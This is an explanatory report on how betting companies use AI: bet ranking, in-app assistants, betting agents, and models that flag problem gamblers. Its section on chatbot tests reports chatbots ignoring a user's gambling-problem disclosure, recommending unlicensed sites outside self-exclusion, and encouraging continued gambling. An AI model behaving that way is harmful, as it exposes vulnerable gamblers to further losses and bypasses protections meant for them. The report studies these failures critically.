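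Past rankings also distort the logs. People tap what is at the top of a screen, so a parlay that has been in the first slot for a month will have many taps, and a model that ignores position will keep it there. Companies can correct for this by shuffling the order of suggestions for a small share of customers.

No betting company appears to have published its ranking target, and it is hard to tell how widely the industry uses such systems. ACMA found that Australian companies use AI to choose which bets to display. James (2025), in *AI As A Tool To Gain, Retain Sports Bettors*, writes that part of the industry is refining AI to show customers the bets it thinks they want, but the article's main interview is with a salesman for Optimove, which sells marketing software to gambling companies. *The State of AI in Gaming 2026* (2026), a survey of 83 gambling companies by the University of Nevada,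 Las Vegas's International Gaming Institute with the accounting firm KPMG, found instead that marketing uses were less common than technology, security and product development, which together made up nearly half of the AI activity reported. The survey included suppliers and land-based casinos, many of which have no app, so it probably understates how much betting apps use AI for marketing.

Zahra Shakeri, a public health researcher at the University of Toronto, argued in the Washington Examiner article *AI tools offer earlier detection of problem gambling* that the question for policymakers is "what objective we allow it to optimize." In the case of the two candidate bets, the same model, using the same data about the same customer, produces a different screen for each objective.

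### Ready-made parlays and in-play prompts

A ready-made parlay saves the customer the work of combining predictions. The app shows a bundle, such as a home win, a goal by the home striker and more than nine corners, with one set of odds and one button. Customers who build their own parlay see the odds for each part as they add it, but those who tap a ready-made one may never see them.

Most of the evidence on people at risk concerns parlays in general, regardless of who put them together. *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences*, an Australian interview study, found that multis, or parlays, were the most popular new type of bet among participants seeking treatment. These participants liked multis partly because a win on a small bet might pay for a bigger one. A participant who was not seeking treatment described placing his usual bets and then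 adding a couple of multis at a dollar for each part. The amounts were small, but they added to his spending instead of replacing other bets. Interviews like these are good evidence of why people choose parlays, but not of how many do.

*Mapping Youth Awareness of Sports Betting Advertising* reports which betting advertisements young people remembered from the 2022 World Cup and which of those appealed to them. Among the 50 or so who remembered advertisements for same-game multis, 48% of those with higher PGSI scores (15 people) found them appealing, compared with 21% of those with lower scores (4 people), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The gap was smaller, and also not significant, for advertisements for bets on single moments in a match, and there was almost no gap for in-play betting. Advertisements for bonus bets and for plain bets on the match result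 did appeal significantly more to the higher-risk group. The study therefore gives only weak support to the idea that complicated bets especially appeal to people at risk.

The evidence on in-play betting is also mixed. Most studies in the systematic review *Clinical Correlates of Sports Betting* linked sports betting to problem gambling. One of them, by Håkansson and Widinghoff, linked problem gambling to combining live betting with online casino games, but found no significant link for live betting alone. This fits the Gambling Commission's finding that casino games, rather than online sports betting, were associated with high PGSI scores. In-play betting still costs customers more if it leads them to bet more often, which depends partly on how easily they can place the bets. Australia prohibits online in-play betting, and the interview study suggests the ban deterred its participants from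 betting in-play.

In the United States, prompts to bet during a match now extend beyond the app. *Prime Video Puts FanDuel Bet Tracking Into Thursday Night Football From Tonight* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that since September 17, 2026, people who watch Thursday Night Football on Amazon's Prime Video and link a FanDuel account can see their live bets, win probabilities and settled parlay legs on the broadcast. Someone chasing losses would see their chance of winning fall in real time, with most of the game left to bet on. No study of this feature seems to exist yet. *Gambling Marketing Strategies and the Internet* summarizes the nearest evidence, a 2017 survey of 639 sports bettors in Queensland. Bettors with more severe problems responded more positively to gambling promotions during televised sport, and bettors' attitudes to the promotions predicted their scores on the Problem Gambling Severity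 Index better than how often they saw the promotions. A display of one's own bets is more personal than a sponsor's logo, so its effect may well be stronger.

### Assistants inside betting apps

More public information is available about FanDuel's AceAI than about any other embedded assistant. When it launched, Daily Racing Form reported that customers could ask, for example, how many points a basketball player had scored in his last three games. Customers can also have AceAI build a parlay, such as one that combines a touchdown by one player with six assists by another. Jon Sadow, the FanDuel executive who led its development, said the company's data would "empower" customers "to make educated decisions."

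The statistics may well help a customer judge a bet, but a parlay built on request still increases the company's expected cut. At the 4.5% margin used above, joining two bets raises it to 8.8%. The published descriptions of AceAI do not mention it explaining this to customers.

Hello Rookie's *FanDuel's AceAI Betting Assistant Hits 158,000 Queries* reports that customers had sent AceAI 158,000 queries by the eve of the 2026 World Cup, when FanDuel was adding soccer. This is a small number for FanDuel, which told Congress that about 3.5 million customers used its spending dashboard, My Spend, during a single football season. The company has not disclosed how many of the queries led to a bet. Hello Rookie, a betting site that offers FanDuel promotional codes, wrote that an assistant helps the business by removing the research that "might otherwise cause casual bettors to sit out games". This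 could work against customers who are trying to cut down, because they want to sit out games.

For the football season that began in September 2026, FanDuel added AI research tools across its sportsbook app and launched a new loyalty program, according to *FanDuel Adds Rewards Club, AI Tools Ahead of NFL Season* (2026).

FanDuel has disclosed some safeguards, but not how they work. *What Does Fair Play Look Like?*, a review of AI in gambling by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, lists helping to detect warning signs of problem gambling and directing customers to sources of help among the functions of FanDuel's assistant, AceAI. In a letter to Congress, FanDuel wrote that its staff monitor "our in-app chat" for statements that suggest distress or a gambling problem, and it committed to immediately and permanently excluding any customer who discloses a gambling problem. But the letter never mentions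 AceAI, and "our in-app chat" may mean only the chat with customer support. It is therefore unclear whether a customer who tells AceAI that they have lost their rent money would be permanently excluded, directed to help, or given the parlay they asked for.

Other companies have added features that do less or more than AceAI:

- Hard Rock Bet has AI Insights, which produces short summaries of a coming match, covering momentum, injuries and changes to the lineup, as described in Briefly's *Hard Rock Bet AI Insights feature explained*. It is a written preview and the customer does not converse with it.
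- BetCris launched betting by chat on WhatsApp in July 2026, using technology from a firm called ChatBet, according to iGB's *Can conversational betting become iGaming's next growth channel?* (2026). Here the betting company comes to the customer's messaging app, where family and friends also write.
- Robinhood, an American share-trading app that also sells contracts on sports results, announced an assistant called Cortex in December 2025. According to Axios' *Robinhood bets on the future of retail investing* (2025), users will be able to talk through trading ideas with it and have it carry out orders. The same announcement promised custom "combos" of contracts, and the Axios reporter could not see how these differed from parlays.

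Some companies also run language models on customers' messages in the background. Fanatics, another American betting company, uses them to look for signs of distress and pass worrying messages to its responsible gambling staff, its head of responsible gaming told the Washington Examiner. DraftKings' chief executive told Fortune (2024) that the company used AI mainly for chatbots, writing code and finding areas to improve. At a company that has both kinds of software, the chatbot that builds a customer's parlay and the model that scans for distress could read the same message, and the company's design would determine whether one can stop the other.

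Few companies seem ready to make that decision carefully. In the UNLV International Gaming Institute's survey, more than 80% of companies used generative AI, but they scored 30 out of 100 for governance, the lowest of the four areas measured. About 15% reported no formal oversight of AI, and a quarter had no structured way to judge whether their AI projects were working. The survey relied on one self-reported response per company, and respondents had little reason to make their governance sound worse than it was. Agents that act on their own remained rare.

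### Independent betting tools and agents

Customers can also get AI betting advice from firms that don't hold their betting accounts. *Sports Betting Goes Agentic*, a summary of reporting by Wired, describes several. MonsterGPT, a chatbot that costs $77 a month, gathers sports data from the web, adds predictions from its owner's algorithm, and keeps a history of the customer's bets to tailor its analysis. Rithmm, which starts at $30 a month, lets customers build their own prediction models and focuses on bets on individual players. *AI Sports Betting in 2026*, a promotional page from RotoGrinders, describes Playbook, a chat assistant in the Action app that suggests bets and parlays and helps customers add them to the bet slip.

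Independent tools have no record of a customer's deposits, limits or risk flags with the betting company unless the customer reports them. MonsterGPT does collect users' betting histories, which can show stakes that grow after each loss. Self-exclusion is also unlikely to stop customers from using these tools, because a subscription to a tipping service is not a gambling account. Someone in their first week of exclusion could still discuss parlays with a chatbot.

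Sire, formerly called DraiftKing, goes further and places the bets. Its agents can react to events during a match faster than a person can, for instance by betting that a tennis player who has just served an ace will serve another. When Wired reported on it, AI agents had little access to bank accounts or services such as PayPal, so Sire's agents paid from a cryptocurrency wallet. Customers buy shares in a pool of bets and divide any profit. Other attempts failed, including Ava, an agent that picked winners in horse races. The blockchain company Zilliqa abandoned it because coordinating the agent, the wallets and the betting sites took too long.

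Slow payment has so far limited how often an agent can bet, but this will matter less as agents gain access to ordinary accounts. An agent could stake £10 on each of 200 points in a tennis match, which a person could hardly do by hand. At a 4.5% margin, and with no better information than the betting company has, it would lose £90 on average.

### Tests of chatbots with people who gamble

The public tests of how chatbots respond to problem gambling have used general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. No outside test of AceAI or any other assistant built into a betting app appears to have been published. These assistants may run on similar models, but they follow the betting company's instructions and perhaps use the customer's account data. Results for general chatbots therefore show which faults to look for in them, but not how often those faults would occur.

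A CNET reporter ran the test closest to the situation in a betting app. According to Freeman News' *I Asked AI Chatbots About Problem Gambling* (2025), a summary from Tulane University's business school, the reporter asked ChatGPT and Gemini for sports betting advice, posted a question that mentioned a gambling problem, then asked for betting advice again. Both chatbots gave recommendations without acknowledging the question about problem gambling.

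Yumei He, a management scientist at Tulane, suggested that the models had probably given more weight to the first request than to the second, and that repeated talk of betting tips was "diluting the safety keyword". This is plausible because a language model produces each reply from the text of the whole conversation, in which the disclosure is one sentence among many. Unless a company builds one, there is no separate record that marks the user as someone with a gambling problem. To confirm the explanation, researchers would have to run many conversations, varying where the disclosure appears and how much betting talk surrounds it. If this explanation is right, the problem is harder for assistants built into betting apps, because almost everything a customer discusses with them is betting.

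Chatbots can also fail by sending people to unlicensed gambling sites. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes a test by Investigate Europe, a group of investigative journalists. Over two weeks in early 2026, its reporters put a range of requests to Meta AI, ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Le Chat in ten European countries, using each country's language. Three quarters of the replies recommended unlicensed sites. In Britain, when a reporter asked for sites that might fall outside the national self-exclusion scheme, all seven chatbots named some.

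That request should have been a warning, since few people need a casino outside the self-exclusion scheme unless they have excluded themselves. Some replies included a caution. Copilot listed casinos in France but cited the risk of fraud and the lack of player protection, and Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed sites. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had refused to facilitate illicit behavior and had given lawful alternatives, and Microsoft said that Copilot has several layers of protection. Meta, X, Mistral, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Investigate Europe. eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds* reports that Google did answer The Guardian, which published a companion test in Britain, and said it designed Gemini to highlight risks where appropriate.

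Guardian reporters tested five chatbots, and only two gave information about where to get help with gambling, according to *AI chatbots point vulnerable users to illegal online gambling* (2026) by CARE, a British charity that campaigns on gambling harm. Some of the chatbots offered to compare inducements to gamble.

The reporters chose requests that were likely to expose faults, so the three-quarters figure does not describe ordinary conversations, and the companies have since updated their models. The finding about unlicensed sites matters less for assistants embedded in betting apps, because a betting company does not want to send its customers elsewhere. But a chatbot that misses an obvious sign of problem gambling when asked for a casino could also miss one when asked for a parlay.

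*Can Large Language Models address problem gambling?*, a study from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, is the only test that relied on clinical judgment. The researchers based nine prompts on the PGSI's questions and submitted them to GPT-4o, through ChatGPT, and to Llama 3.1, through Meta AI. They then recruited 23 gambling treatment professionals with more than 17,000 hours of combined experience. The professionals wrote their own reply to each prompt, chose between the two models' replies without knowing which model wrote which, and explained their choice.

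Llama's replies won more votes on seven of the nine prompts, although the overall preference was slight. The professionals' comments are more useful than the ranking, which doesn't establish whether either model's replies are good enough. The professionals found strengths in the replies, but also wordiness, language that readers could easily misunderstand, and in some cases encouragement to keep gambling. That encouragement is the most serious fault, because no reply to someone who describes a PGSI symptom should contain it. Each prompt was a separate message, so the study could not detect the kind of dilution that CNET's reporter ran into. Both models date from 2024.

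### How language models gamble

When an agent chooses the bets and stakes, its betting behavior matters as well as its replies. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on a simulated slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so each bet lost 10% of the stake on average. Four were commercial models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini), and two were small models with downloadable weights (Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B). Each game started with $100 and ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. The best way to keep the money was to stop at once.

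In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could stake any amount from $5 to $100. Depending on the model, 0% to 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy with fixed stakes, compared with 5% to 72% when models chose their own. After a single loss, models that chose their own stakes raised the share of their balance at risk by 58%. With fixed stakes the share rose by 10%, only because the balance had shrunk.

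To find out which freedom did the damage, Lee and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B one more at a time:

| What the model could decide | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the stake, fixed at $70 | 2% |
| One stake of up to $70, kept for the whole game | 5% |
| A new stake of up to $70 every round | 85% |
| A new stake every round, up to the whole balance | 80% |

The jump came when the model could choose again after a loss. It usually quit at the first loss when the stake was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could change the stake. Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern more weakly, with bankruptcies rising from 1% to 15%. Part of the gap arose because the two models never placed a bet in many fixed-stake games.

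In a second experiment, the models chose each round between leaving safely and three gambles that all lost money on average. When the prompt encouraged a model to set its own profit goal, the bankruptcy rate rose from about 19% to about 36%. In nearly half of those games the model raised its target during play, so the goal often did not work as a stopping point. Instructing a model to maximize the reward did not cause a similar rise in bankruptcies. In the slot machine games, an instruction to maximize expected value narrowed the gap between fixed and free stakes.

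Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" to describe a pattern of choices and do not claim that a model craves anything. For a betting app, the pattern alone is a concern. A customer who has lost £300 and tells an agent to win it back gives it a goal, and an agent that decides how much to stake on each bet has the freedom that did the most harm in the experiment. All six models were small or are now old, so current ones may behave better, but a company can easily repeat the tests before letting an agent stake a customer's money.

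*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real football odds, where skill could in principle make a profit. Models bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season one matchday at a time, with historical statistics and the tools to build their own prediction models. The odds included a margin of about 5.3%. Every model lost money on average over five runs, and several went broke in some runs. The best model, GPT-5.4, lost 8% on average. Only 3 of 25 runs ended in profit.

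The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of one's money to stake. If a bet wins with probability p and pays r pounds of profit for each pound staked, the fraction to stake is

f = (r × p − (1 − p)) / r

For the tennis bet at odds of 1.91, r is 0.91. At the true probability of 50%, the result is negative, so the agent should not bet. But an agent that wrongly puts the probability at 55% stakes 5.5% of its money on a bet that loses 4.5% of the stake on average. KellyBench required a bet on every matchday but allowed bets of a penny, so an agent that recognized it had no advantage could have kept nearly all its money.

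Four agents did better at the 2026 World Cup, where only Claude lost money overall. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) followed Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok through all 104 matches. All their profit came from bets that agreed with the market's favorite. Bets against the market won 21% to 40% of the time and lost money for every agent except Grok, which made only five. Claude cited the market price in every forecast but still bet against it 58% of the time. One tournament is a short test, and the same bets might have lost money in a year when favorites won less often.

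The agents also differed in how much they staked. Grok staked more when it was more confident, but Gemini staked close to the $100 maximum nearly every time, averaging $84, and its balance swung more than any other agent's. For a customer who is already borrowing to bet, a few losing bets of that size could empty the account even if the agent's picks were sound over the whole tournament.

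## How software flags customers who may have a gambling problem

A betting company that wants to keep offers away from customers at risk has to find them first, because few identify themselves. Software can look for them in two ways, which a company can use together. A fixed trigger flags an account as at risk when it crosses a preset limit, such as six deposits in a day. A trained model learns from past customers which combinations of numbers tend to go with a gambling problem, then scores every account.

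### Fixed triggers

Companies watch for fairly standard signs. In Britain, five large gambling companies agreed on a minimum list that includes spending above the customer's norm, late-night play, frequent or failed deposits and reversed withdrawals, according to *AI and player risk identification and response* (Ghaharian, Soligo and Bischoff, 2025), a University of Nevada, Las Vegas report for the Massachusetts gambling regulator. Britain's regulator requires companies to act on such signs, and New Jersey makes some triggers mandatory.

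Triggers are easy to check. Staff can tell customers exactly why the software flagged them, and a regulator can confirm from the records that the rule worked when it should have. Triggers also need no training data, so a new company can use them from its first day.

Fixed thresholds can flag the wrong customers. A rule that flags six deposits in 24 hours would never catch a customer who makes five deposits every Saturday for a year, but it would flag one who deposits £5 six times during a World Cup final. A limit in pounds ignores differences in income. Rules that compare customers with their own past, for example by flagging anyone who doubles their usual stakes, solve part of this problem, but they miss people who have bet too much since opening the account, because their usual betting is already heavy.

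### Trained models

A trained model starts from the same kind of account summary as the uplift score. The simplest common type, logistic regression, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to a constant and converts the total into a probability. With invented weights, it might look like this:

z = −4 + 0.6 × (deposits per active day) + 0.8 × (1 if stakes usually grow after a loss, otherwise 0)

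probability = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A customer who deposits once per active day and doesn't raise stakes after losses gets a z of −3.4 and a probability of about 3%. A customer who deposits four times per active day and raises stakes after losses gets −0.8, or 31%. If the company sets its cutoff at 20%, the software flags only the second customer. Other models, such as XGBoost, combine hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. They can pick up combinations of behaviors that a simple sum misses, but they are harder to explain.

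Some vendors therefore supply reasons along with the score. Francesco Rodano of Playtech, which owns the widely cited tool BetBuddy, said in Vixio's *Artificial Intelligence Set To Play Significant Role In Identifying Problem Gamblers* (2026) that the tool matches customers' behavior with that of "known risky gamblers" and identifies the markers behind each score, such as declined deposits or long sessions. The systematic review *Online Gambling Detection Systems* describes a newer design in which a language model writes a justification for each classification. A fluent explanation helps the staff member who has to phone the customer, but it doesn't make the score more accurate.

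### What each label misses

A model can only learn to predict its label, the answer recorded in its training data. Nobody has clinical diagnoses for thousands of betting customers, so researchers and companies use substitutes. Ghaharian and colleagues reviewed 68 studies of customers' gambling records, 43 of which tried to predict harm. Fifteen of those used self-exclusion as the label, 11 used a questionnaire such as the PGSI, and 10 used risk scores that a company or its software had assigned. Most of the rest used account closure.

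Self-exclusion is a popular training label because every company already has the data. *Using machine learning to predict self-exclusion status in online gamblers* (Finkenwirth, MacDonald and colleagues, 2020) used it for customers of PlayNow, British Columbia's gambling site. But it misses most customers with a gambling problem. At the Australian company mentioned earlier, 0.45% of customers had excluded themselves. If 3% had a gambling problem, at most 15% of those had excluded themselves, and a model trained on this label would learn to treat the rest as healthy.

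Some people who exclude themselves from gambling may have no gambling problem, or at least none that shows in the data. *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2026) cites a study of 7,732 self-excluders. Half of those who chose a six-month exclusion had held their account for less than a week, and almost a fifth had gambled for less than 24 hours.

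PGSI answers come closer to what the company wants to know, and they include people who have never asked for help. But customers may lie or answer carelessly. Auer and Griffiths dropped everyone who finished the nine questions in under a minute, which cut their sample from 2,130 to 1,611 and removed eight of the ten people with the maximum score of 27. The questions also cover a year of gambling with any company, whereas the account data usually covers one company and often only the past month, so some customers with high scores will have unremarkable account data.

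Staff can base their judgments on information missing from the data, such as a customer's tone on a phone call. A model trained on those judgments learns to copy the staff, including their blind spots, because customers nobody reviewed are labeled safe. Tools that match customers with "known" risky gamblers have the same problem, since someone had to identify those gamblers first. The problem is worse when the labels come from a set of triggers, because the model then mostly learns to reproduce the triggers.

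### How accurate the models are

Researchers usually summarize a model's accuracy with the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen problem gambler than to a randomly chosen customer without a problem. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.0.

In the newest study of sports betting, *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors* (2025), Heirene, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites, linked the answers to account records, and trained models to identify customers who scored 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). The most useful predictors in the account records were age, deposits per active day, average stake and days since the last bet. Thirty days of records worked as well as six months, so a company could start scoring customers soon after they join.

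Auer and Griffiths used the same PGSI cutoff on a North American site that sells lottery tickets, casino games, bingo and sports bets. They excluded customers who only played the lottery, who rarely reported problems, and trained five types of model on the remaining 963, of whom only 121 had bet on sports. Auer works for Neccton, which sells risk-scoring software to gambling companies, although the results do little to promote such software. They also describe a French study by Perrot and colleagues, which had a much larger sample of people who bet on poker, horse races and sports.

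| Study | Customers | AUROC | Problem gamblers caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heirene and colleagues | 1,470 | 0.74–0.75 | 65–76% | 33–50% |
| Auer and Griffiths (best model) | 963 | 0.79 | 52% | 23% |
| Perrot and colleagues | 8,172 | 0.72–0.82 | 85% | – |

The ranges for what Heirene and colleagues' models caught and flagged come from the University of Sydney's summary of the study and cover the various models they built. Auer and Griffiths tested their models on a fifth of their sample. That fifth would have contained only about 30 problem gamblers, so their percentages could easily have been ten points higher or lower.

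The French model correctly classified 84% of people with no gambling problem and 85% of those scoring 8 or more, but only 12% of those at moderate risk. Companies therefore cannot count on software to find moderate-risk customers, who would benefit most from early help.

Overall accuracy, the figure vendors are most likely to advertise, can be close to meaningless. One of Auer and Griffiths' models classified 83% of customers correctly but identified only 3% of the problem gamblers. Its accuracy was high because it flagged almost nobody and about 83% of the sample had no gambling problem.

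The best-known Canadian model, from Quebec's provincial gambling site, reached an AUROC of 0.84. Auer and Griffiths suspect that this is partly because the sample included many people who had hardly gambled in the past year and were easy to classify. *Development and 30-Month Revalidation of a Machine Learning System* reports that the model remained stable in practice, based on surveys of 9,145 users in 2019 and another 11,258 in 2022. In *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers*, which used data from several companies, models built on customers in some countries gave reasonable predictions for customers in others. Repeated deposits within a session and the use of several payment methods were among the signs that predicted self-exclusion.

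Results across the literature are uneven. Ghaharian and colleagues rated the performance of 20 of the 43 predictive studies as strong, which usually meant an AUROC above 0.75, and 14 as weak. Thirteen reported too few measures to judge properly. They also scored 65 indicators by how often studies had used them and how good those studies were. The top three were the largest deposit, the total deposited and the number of deposits. These are the best-studied signs but not necessarily the most predictive, because the score doesn't measure how much each one adds to a prediction. Deposits per day also ranked near the top in Heirene and colleagues' models, so there is a good case for monitoring deposits.

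The review could not include the commercial tools, including BetBuddy and Mindway AI, because the vendors publish too little about how the tools work. The software that flags most customers may be better or worse than anything in the table.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even a fairly good model will be wrong about most of the people it flags, because most customers don't have a gambling problem. If an app has 100,000 customers and 3% of them, or 3,000, have a gambling problem, a model that catches 70% of those correctly flags 2,100 people. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 97,000 customers, or 9,700 people, then only about 18% of the 11,800 people flagged have a gambling problem.

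The share depends heavily on how common the problem is. The same model would do as follows with other groups of customers:

| Customers with a problem | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 9,900 | 7% |
| 3% | 2,100 | 9,700 | 18% |
| 8.7% (the French regulator's estimate) | 6,090 | 9,130 | 40% |
| 17% | 11,900 | 8,300 | 59% |

The last row is close to the rate of problem gambling in the studies. In Auer and Griffiths' sample of 963, 17.4% were problem gamblers, and Heirene and colleagues' figures imply a similar rate. If a company flags customers across its whole customer base, a smaller share of flags will be right than the reported "up to 50%".

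The example also overstates the software's accuracy. Heirene and colleagues' models wrongly flagged between 16% and 29% of customers who were not at high risk. If 3% of customers had a problem, only 7% to 11% of those models' flags would be correct. Raising the cutoff for flagging a customer makes a larger share of flags correct but misses more people with a problem. If a model wrongly flagged only 1% of customers without a problem and caught 30% of those with one, 48% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 2,100 of the 3,000 customers with a problem.

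Whether 18% is good enough depends on what the flag is used for. In the earlier example, a £10 free bet left each customer at risk £14.05 worse off on average and each of the others £2.86 better off. Withholding it from all 11,800 flagged customers would therefore save the 2,100 at risk about £29,500 and cost the other 9,700 about £27,700. The case for withholding it is much stronger than the small difference between those totals suggests, because the customers at risk may be betting their rent money, while the others would each lose only £2.86 on average.

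Closing accounts on the same evidence would be hard to defend. For every customer the company was right about, more than four others would lose access to a legal product, some with bets still running. Customers who did have a problem could open an account elsewhere the same evening. For the same reason, the University of Sydney's summary recommends using the models to guide proportionate support and warns against labeling customers as problem gamblers.

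Customers the software does not flag may still have a gambling problem. In the example, 900 of the 88,200 unflagged customers do.

### Customers with several accounts

Each company sees only its own part of a customer's gambling. Somebody who loses £150 a week with each of four companies loses £600 a week in total, but won't set off a £500 weekly trigger at any of them. A model has the same limitation, and it can treat a week of heavy betting on a rival's app as a week of light gambling.

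Asking customers how many accounts they hold is an inexpensive partial remedy, but it seems to help much less than asking how satisfied they are with their gambling. Heirene and colleagues credit these two survey answers with most of the improvement over account data. In the University of Sydney's breakdown, the number of accounts alone raised the AUROC from 0.752 to 0.758, satisfaction alone raised it to 0.837, and both together raised it to 0.850. The satisfaction question raised the AUROC more than five extra months of betting records did. I expect a smaller gain in a live app, because people answered the question in the same sitting as the PGSI, and customers who learn that an unhappy answer stops their bonuses may give a happier one.

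Knowing what happens in a customer's accounts is much more informative than knowing how many there are, but it requires companies to share data. Ghaharian and colleagues report that countries with a single state gambling company can already follow a customer across products, but most others lack the systems or laws to do so. They describe two data-sharing efforts, GamProtect in Britain and a clearinghouse run by the Responsible Online Gaming Association in the United States. Open banking, which lets customers share their bank transactions with another firm, would reveal deposits at every company. Some of the eight experts they interviewed thought companies might avoid it, because a company that can see harm may be liable for ignoring it. France's regulator already sees every licensed company's data, which may be one reason it counted so many more likely problem gamblers than the companies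 did.

### What chat text could add

Most PGSI questions are about consequences that deposit records don't show, but customers write about them. Regulators recommend treating contact from customers as a sign of risk, but only one of the 68 studies in the Las Vegas review included it. The reviewers think language models will make this text much easier to analyze.

Chat messages would probably identify far fewer customers with a gambling problem than account data does, but most of the flags would be correct, whereas most flags from account data are wrong. Suppose that in a given month one in 50 customers with a gambling problem writes something like "I've lost the rent again," and that one in 5,000 of the others writes something the software mistakes for it, perhaps as a joke. Among the same 100,000 customers, that gives 60 correct flags and about 19 wrong ones, so 76% are correct. If the model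 has already flagged the account, and the errors of the two methods are independent, the share rises to about 95%. These rates are guesses, but the pattern probably holds. A clear statement from a customer therefore deserves a stronger response than any score, but a company that waits for such statements will miss nearly all customers with a gambling problem.

### The risk models DraftKings shelved

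DraftKings had employees working on this problem but decided not to use their work. Jake Shannin, who was on one of the teams, told The New York Times, in a report quoted by Defector, that "even with simple rules" the team could do better than guesswork at predicting which customers would later need the company to intervene. In early 2025, the team prepared to present its model to company officials, including Lori Kalani, the chief responsible gambling officer, but the meeting was canceled the day it was due to take place. Two other former employees said DraftKings had also shelved two similar attempts.

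Kalani said the company's leaders had decided together not to use such predictions, which they didn't consider "evidence-based," and called the existing system a "better methodology." Chief executive Jason Robins has since accused the newspaper of publishing "slanderous" stories about the company for a decade (Gonzalez, 2026, *DraftKings CEO Says New York Times Has Been Writing 'Slanderous' Stories*).

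The studies support Shannin's modest claim. An AUROC of 0.74 is well above guessing, and in Auer and Griffiths' comparison plain logistic regression beat all four more complicated methods. However, Shannin was talking about predicting future problems, while most of the studies with PGSI scores detect problems people already have. For prediction, *Online Problem Gambling* cites an early study of 530 sports bettors at the betting company bwin. It used only their first month of betting to identify a high-risk group, and 70% of that group later excluded themselves or closed their accounts. People close accounts for many reasons, so that figure overstates how many had a problem. The review protocol *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field* also cites work in which the first seven days of play predicted later high-risk gambling.

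Dozens of studies had been published by the time Kalani made her claim, so it is wrong if it means that no evidence exists. A narrower version is more reasonable, since few of the studies use American customers, most flags would be wrong, and a model that works in Quebec may not work at DraftKings. Those are reasons to test a model, as the team had apparently been doing, and to limit what a flag can trigger. They don't show that the existing system is better. DraftKings would have to compare the two on the same customers to show that, and it has published no such comparison.

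At least one rival, Fanatics, made the opposite choice. Its head of responsible gaming told the Washington Examiner that it uses Neccton's risk scores to decide which customers its staff should review first, and that it follows New Jersey's practices even in states that don't require monitoring. This doesn't prove that the scores work, particularly since he said that Neccton's algorithm is proprietary and "we don't touch" it.

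DraftKings was willing to try out its elasticity model on customers even though that model also made predictions about individuals, which is harder for the company to explain. A mistake by that model cost DraftKings a free bet, whereas a mistaken risk flag could lose it a profitable customer. That may explain why the company asked for more evidence for risk flags, but it has nothing to do with which prediction is more accurate.

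## What happens after a customer is flagged, and what helps

A company can respond to a risk flag with anything from showing a message to closing the account. Many of the best studies of these responses come from state-owned gambling companies in the Nordic countries, which have less reason than private companies to fear losing heavy bettors. The results may not fully apply to an app like DraftKings.

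### Messages and pop-ups

The mildest response is a pop-up or email with a warning, a fact about gambling or the amount the customer has lost. The customer can usually close it and keep betting.

*Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players* (Arshad, Lakew and colleagues, 2026) analyzed an experiment on 18,981 new casino customers of Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company. On their third day of play, the company randomly assigned them to a 49-second video about misconceptions such as the idea that a losing streak makes a win more likely, a three-question quiz on the same points, or nothing. Of those who could skip the video, 7% finished it, compared with 98% of those who had to finish it before playing. Over the next 12 weeks, neither the video nor the quiz significantly changed how much customers gambled or whether they used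 protective tools. Norsk Tipping ran the experiment, and a commissioned research contract paid for the lead author's work.

Few of these customers can have had a gambling problem so early, so a message might work better on flagged sports bettors, but other tests give little reason to expect that. Riley, Oakes and Lawn (2024), in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, reviewed 55 studies, including nine of generic pop-ups, and found mixed results. None of the nine involved sports betting. In one laboratory experiment, people who saw messages asking them to reflect on their play bet more slowly during losing streaks but raised their stakes.

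Feedback about a customer's own gambling looks more promising. In one study, a pop-up told people who had played 1,000 games in a row that very few others did so, and their sessions were shorter than those of people who saw a generic message. But in another study, people who screened positive for gambling problems were more likely than others to unsubscribe from feedback.

Inviting customers to take a gambling self-test has not worked either. In an experiment with 12,000 customers, Jonsson, Lakew and Linder (2025) found that the invitation changed neither their gambling nor their use of protective tools. Banks can also send messages, and they see payments to every betting company. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Financial institutions as harm reducers* (2026) describes a trial in which weekly gambling deposits fell by 3.0% among customers told how much they had spent and by 1.2% among those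 told about free tools, but neither result was statistically significant.

### Prompts to set a limit

A limit prompt asks the customer to set a deposit limit. The clearest trial is *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019). A publicly governed company in Finland's Åland Islands randomly assigned new customers to see a prompt at one of three moments or not at all. The researchers followed 4,328 of these customers, all mainly slots players, for 90 days.

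| When the prompt appeared | Customers who set a limit |
|---|---|
| During registration | 45.0% |
| Before the first deposit | 38.8% |
| After the first deposit | 21.9% |
| Never | 6.5% |

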